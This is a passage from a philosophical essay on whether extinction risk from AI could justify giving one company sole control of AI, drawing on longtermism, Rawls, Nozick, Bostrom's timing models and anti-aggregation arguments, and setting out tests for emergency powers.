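Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone might accept the risk that the favoured company never gives up its power, because extinction is permanent and even a bad government can fall after a century. If the fifty-year law made extinction less likely, Rawls's limits on what a generation must sacrifice could seem to apply only in safer times.

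This is the strongest case for concentrated AI control. Much of its philosophical support comes from longtermism.

### Counting future people

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their argument starts from how many people may still be born. If humanity lasts a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, there will be 100 trillion future people. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years in which the Earth stays habitable.

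A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of future people, while the possibility that people will settle other star systems or build conscious computer programs raises it enormously. Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate of this number is at least 10²⁴.

The value of a cut in extinction risk, in expected lives, is the size of the cut multiplied by the number of people whose lives depend on it. The table uses a cautious figure of 10¹⁴ people.

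| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives among 8 billion people now alive | Expected lives among 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 10 billion |
| One percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |

A parliament that considered only the last column would pass the fifty-year law to cut the risk by one in a million, even if it expected the company's misrule to kill 50 million people.

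The same multiplication can count against the law. If putting the most capable AI in one company's hands *raised* the risk by one in a million, the expected loss would also be 100 million lives. The result then depends almost entirely on whether the law raises or lowers the risk, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million effect on an event that has never happened.

It is also somewhat fanatical to chase tiny chances of enormous gains. Barrett and Schmidt imagine a choice between saving a hundred lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The second saves a thousand lives in expectation, yet many people would think it mad to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill list this worry among the weakest points in their own case. Barrett and Schmidt reply that the worry matters less for institutions, which have a much better chance of making a difference than a single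 donor. This reply helps the defender of concentrated control only if she can point to a reduction in risk large enough for others to assess.

Philosophers have not settled these questions. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, bring together supporters and critics of the view.

### When the stakes outweigh rights

Even if human survival would be enormously good, it doesn't follow that people may do anything to secure it. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen describes two reasons why people may not be required, or even allowed, to bring about the best outcome. There may be side-constraints, such as fundamental rights, that forbid some acts even when they would have the best results. People may also have prerogatives, which let them give their own interests extra weight.

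Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. Its main premise is that people ought to choose one of the best options when three conditions hold:

- The difference in value between the options is very large.
- The choice involves no serious side-constraint.
- The personal sacrifice is comparatively minor.

Greaves and MacAskill support the premise with examples. Most people reject Immanuel Kant's view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life. In wartime, governments ask citizens to give up luxuries and live apart from their families, and many citizens accept this because so much is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill then argue that decisions about the far future also meet the conditions. Their clearest cases are choosing a career and deciding which causes to donate to.

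The version that Barrett and Schmidt adapted for institutions, which earlier gave a reason to override voters, leaves out the second and third conditions, so high stakes are enough on their own. The defender of the fifty-year law needs this broader version, because the law takes equal political liberty away from everyone outside one company. If politics has any serious side-constraints, protecting equal political liberty is surely one. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also notes that the duty Greaves and MacAskill defend applies only where there are no serious side-constraints.

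Greaves and MacAskill address the harder kind of case in a footnote. They ask whether longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-term effects by making the world more liberal and democratic. They answer that it would not, because constraints this serious are nearly absolute and there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

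The first of these answers is open to challenge. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the original principle extremely modest, because moderate deontology, which holds that rights usually forbid an act whatever its benefits, still allows people to override even the most serious constraints in some cases. A moderate deontologist might say, for example, that a government may not lock up an innocent man to prevent a riot, but may quarantine him to stop a plague that would kill millions.

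This seems right, since it would be hard to insist on everyone's equal say over AI if everyone would certainly die as a result. So the defender of concentrated control can overcome the constraint in principle, but she still has to show how much is at stake and whether the 10¹⁴ possible people should be counted.

### A world where anyone could cause a disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a more concrete reason to surrender liberty. As Barrett and Schmidt describe it, he asks whether humanity has been lucky that every known way of causing a global disaster is expensive and difficult. Someone might discover how to build a nuclear weapon in a garage, or how anyone with a chemistry degree could make a virus that would kill everyone. Bostrom suggests that governments might then have to violate people's freedom and privacy on a massive scale, perhaps by tracking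 their movements with cameras.

Ordinary policing might fail. If, hypothetically, one person in ten million would use such a weapon, there would be about 800 such people in the world. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight, and one might be enough. Capable AI could bring this situation closer by telling anyone who asked how to make the virus.

The hypothesis gives a strong reason to restrict some liberties, but a weaker one to concentrate control of AI. A country could inspect every laboratory that makes DNA and require AI companies to block dangerous requests. Everyone would have less privacy and freedom, but nobody would have a higher political rank, and courts could still hear complaints. Rawls allows such equal restrictions when they protect liberty, and gives a ban on weapons as an example.

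A defender could reply that only a very powerful controller could watch so many people, but whoever runs the cameras can also use them to track political opponents. Barrett and Schmidt point out that longtermists have reasons of their own to protect freedom, because nobody can be sure which values are correct and lock-in is less likely in a free society.

### Whether a generation must have successors

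Rawls's savings principle seems to rest on the assumption that a generation will have successors. If humanity died out, there would be no later people to lack courts or schools. Barrett and Schmidt therefore ask whom we would have treated unjustly if nobody came after us.

The survival argument could appeal to duties to three different groups:

- **People alive now.** A baby born this morning may live into the next century. Anyone who recklessly caused her death would clearly wrong her.
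- **Whoever lives later.** If there are people in 2150, they have a claim to just institutions, even though nobody can yet say who they will be. This is the duty that the savings principle covers.
- **People who will live only if humanity survives.** The figure of 10¹⁴ matters most if the living have a duty to make sure that these people come to exist.

The duty to the third group is the most doubtful. Most people don't think that a couple who decide against having children have wronged the children they might have had.

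The savings principle therefore supports the survival argument only where it concerns the risk that later generations are ruined, not the risk that they never exist. An AI disaster that left a million survivors under warlords would violate the principle, but one that left no survivors apparently would not. Rawls's principle covers only what generations owe their successors, and this result would be absurd only if the principle were taken as a full account of why disasters are bad. Extinction would also kill eight billion people, which is wrong for reasons unrelated to saving.

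The original position doesn't clearly establish a duty to ensure that humanity survives. On Mogensen's evidential reading, the choosers have a reason to prefer a principle under which humanity continues, but that reason is self-interested and depends on later people being better off.

A defender might instead appeal to the natural duty to further just institutions, since a world without people has none. Barrett and Schmidt show that this duty is hard to extend to possible people. Extinction would perfectly satisfy a duty to minimize injustice, while a duty to maximize justice would require the living to produce as many people as they can govern justly, even though nobody thinks a country becomes more just merely by growing.

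Person-affecting views go further, holding that a choice can be good or bad only for particular people, so failing to create happy people is no loss. Greaves and MacAskill object that climate policy also changes who is born. If the living could ignore effects on future people for that reason, they could ignore most of the damage from climate change. This is a good reply when it concerns the people who will live in 2150, whoever they are. But someone can accept a duty not to leave those people a ruined climate and still deny a duty to ensure that anyone is alive then.

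Extinction could still be a terrible loss even if it wronged nobody who might have lived. Preventing it would then be a matter of beneficence, the duty to do good, rather than justice. Rawls ranks justice above the general good, so the prospect of 10¹⁴ future people gives a government a reason to spend more on survival but not to make political liberty unequal. Thornley reports an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction over the next century by about one in 2.2 million. With 10¹⁴ future people, that spending would save about 45 million lives in expectation without taking away anyone's vote.

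### Small chances spread over many people

Another reply accepts that future people count, but denies that tiny benefits to huge numbers of them can outweigh a grave loss to a few. In *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, Curran (2022) imagines a philanthropist who can pay either to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or to fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people. The research would halve each person's one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, saving 50 lives in expectation.

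Curran argues that Arthur should treat the patients if small claims can't be added together. Each patient stands to avoid almost certain death, while each citizen gains only a chance of five in ten million. She compares this with the case of Harry, who sees a child choking across the road. Crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him, but he would be wrong to put that risk ahead of the child's life. She therefore thinks such small risks are not even relevant when someone else faces near-certain death.

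One could object that Arthur should consider how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be. This objection works if each citizen's risk is independent, because then about 50 more people would die without the research. But an AI catastrophe would kill either everyone in the country or nobody. The research has a 99.99995% chance of making no difference, so Arthur can't tell the patients that he let them die to save 50 others. Heikkinen (2022) raises a related challenge in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*.

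Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning excuses too much. A Briton who joined the army in the Second World War hardly changed any other individual's prospects, but he may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that such cases differ from choosing to abandon identifiable people.

Curran's argument matters for AI when an unchecked controller would do serious and predictable harm to particular people. Suppose the company would almost certainly imprison a few hundred journalists, while its rule would cut everyone else's risk of death by one in a million. On her view, the journalists' claims take priority, however many other people there are.

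Her argument is much weaker if the reduction in risk is large. If Harry faced a 5% chance of being killed on the road, few people would blame him for staying put. Similarly, if concentrated control reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, every living person would have a substantial claim in its favour, and a defender wouldn't need to add up tiny chances.

### The eight billion people alive now

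Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save about 80 million people alive today, in expectation. Barrett and Schmidt report that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley claim more broadly that most longtermist measures against existential risk would also be a high priority for someone who cared only about people alive today. (Existential risks threaten extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers.) The survival argument may therefore not depend on concern for future generations.

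The argument from the safety of living people also fits Rawls's theory better. The people who give up some liberty are the same people who become safer, so they receive the compensation he requires. Since the dead have no liberties, preventing their deaths can count as restricting liberty for the sake of liberty. A defender of this version has to show only that citizens could reasonably accept the restriction as protection for themselves, not that a large number of possible people can outweigh justice.

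But the living also have reasons to want advanced AI soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of existing people. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

In his simplest model, people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, provided it doesn't kill everyone first. Even if the chance of universal death is 97%, a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, still more than 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 33%.

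The 97% figure has the same weakness as the longtermist sums, because it relies on a small chance of an enormous gain outweighing a nearly certain death. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. When he accounts for this risk aversion, the best launch date moves later.

Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the people now alive. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly that many people die in 470 days. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, the cut in risk justifies delaying it by about 15 months. Someone who also counted 10¹⁴ future people would accept a delay of about 16,000 years. A defender who relies on the living therefore has a more secure argument, but it supports a much shorter restriction.

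Bostrom's more detailed models often lead to the same conclusion. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. Longer waits make sense if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, or if other medical advances sharply reduce the number of deaths. He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

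Delay is worse for some people than for others. A healthy woman of 25 can wait ten years for safer AI, but a man with heart disease may not live that long. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, so concern for the least advantaged doesn't automatically support slowing down.

His comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient may choose a dangerous operation for himself, but that doesn't entitle his doctor to perform it on people who haven't agreed to it. If building superintelligence resembles an operation on everyone, people have a strong claim to a say in when it happens, and concentrated control would deny them that.

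Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls such acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In an online discussion, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter expects people to quote the paper's calculations as support for going faster. Someone who appears to be the paper's author replies that he wouldn't endorse the perspective all things considered, though it may be one part of a more plausible view.

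### Rawls and Nozick on extreme cases

Rawls concedes that his ranking will no doubt fail in the more extreme and tangled cases of nonideal theory, the part of his theory that deals with bad conditions and with injustice by others. In such cases we may find no satisfactory answer. He says we must try to "postpone the day of reckoning" for as long as possible, and arrange society so that it never comes.

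The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick defends rights even more strictly, but he too hesitates over whether they hold in a catastrophe. Barrett and Schmidt cite a footnote in his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for the view that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override freedom and property rights, though the footnote mostly leaves the question open.

So opponents of concentrated control can't settle the argument by citing Rawls's ranking. But some limits may still hold even where the ranking fails. Firefighters may break down a door to reach a fire but may not keep the house, and similarly, an emergency that justified taking control of AI would not by itself justify keeping it afterward.

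Rawls's advice about postponing the day of reckoning also applies before an emergency begins. A government that refuses to train inspectors or negotiate with rival countries, then announces that only sole control can save everyone, has helped create the emergency it describes. The danger may still be real, but citizens have good reason not to trust that government with unchecked power.

### What an emergency claim has to show

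Neither philosopher gives a test for emergencies. Rawls's conditions for restricting liberty suggest four things that a defender of emergency AI control would have to show, though applying those conditions to human survival goes beyond what he wrote.

A defender of concentrated control first has to show that it would reduce the overall risk. A lower chance of an accident isn't enough if theft or a coup becomes more likely, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that even a merger of Western AI projects would help on balance. The controller must also be willing to act on bad news, because, as Bostrom observes, safety tests have value only if the people in charge let the results change their decisions. A company that would lose billions by delaying a launch, and that no court can overrule, has a strong reason to explain away a failed test.

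The next test is necessity, which compares sole control with the best milder policy. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%. Sole control would lower it to 5%, while inspections and mandatory pauses, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed, would lower it to 5.5%. Giving up the courts would then reduce the risk by only half a percentage point more than the milder policy. That still amounts to 40 million expected lives among people alive today, so a defender of sole control who could establish the difference would have a serious argument. But forecasts of AI risk differ by tens of percentage points, and nobody can yet tell 5% from 5.5%. With estimates this rough, the milder policy seems the better choice, because citizens can tighten it if it fails but may be unable to take power back from a sole controller.

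The restriction must also take away as little liberty as possible. If the danger comes from training very large models, the emergency authority needs power over large data centres, but not over what newspapers print or who receives the profits from existing AI. The rules should apply equally to everyone where possible. If the authority closes an engineer's laboratory by mistake, she should be able to appeal to a judge. Judges could hear evidence in private if publishing it would help someone build a weapon.

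Finally, the power needs an end date that someone other than its holder can enforce. The work on timing gives a rough idea of how long a pause might need to last. A few months or years may be enough to study a newly built system before releasing it, while fifty years would need a very different justification. Parliament could vote on an extension after seeing the evidence.

A defender might answer that some dangers never end. If people learn how to make a deadly virus in a garage, they will still know how in fifty years. This is a fair objection to a fixed end date, but a danger that lasts forever isn't an emergency, and the rules for handling it become part of the constitution. Rawls would let such rules be permanent if they restricted everyone equally and protected liberty overall, but he would not exempt them from courts and elections. Democracies, for example, have guarded plutonium since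 the 1940s under laws that their parliaments can still change.
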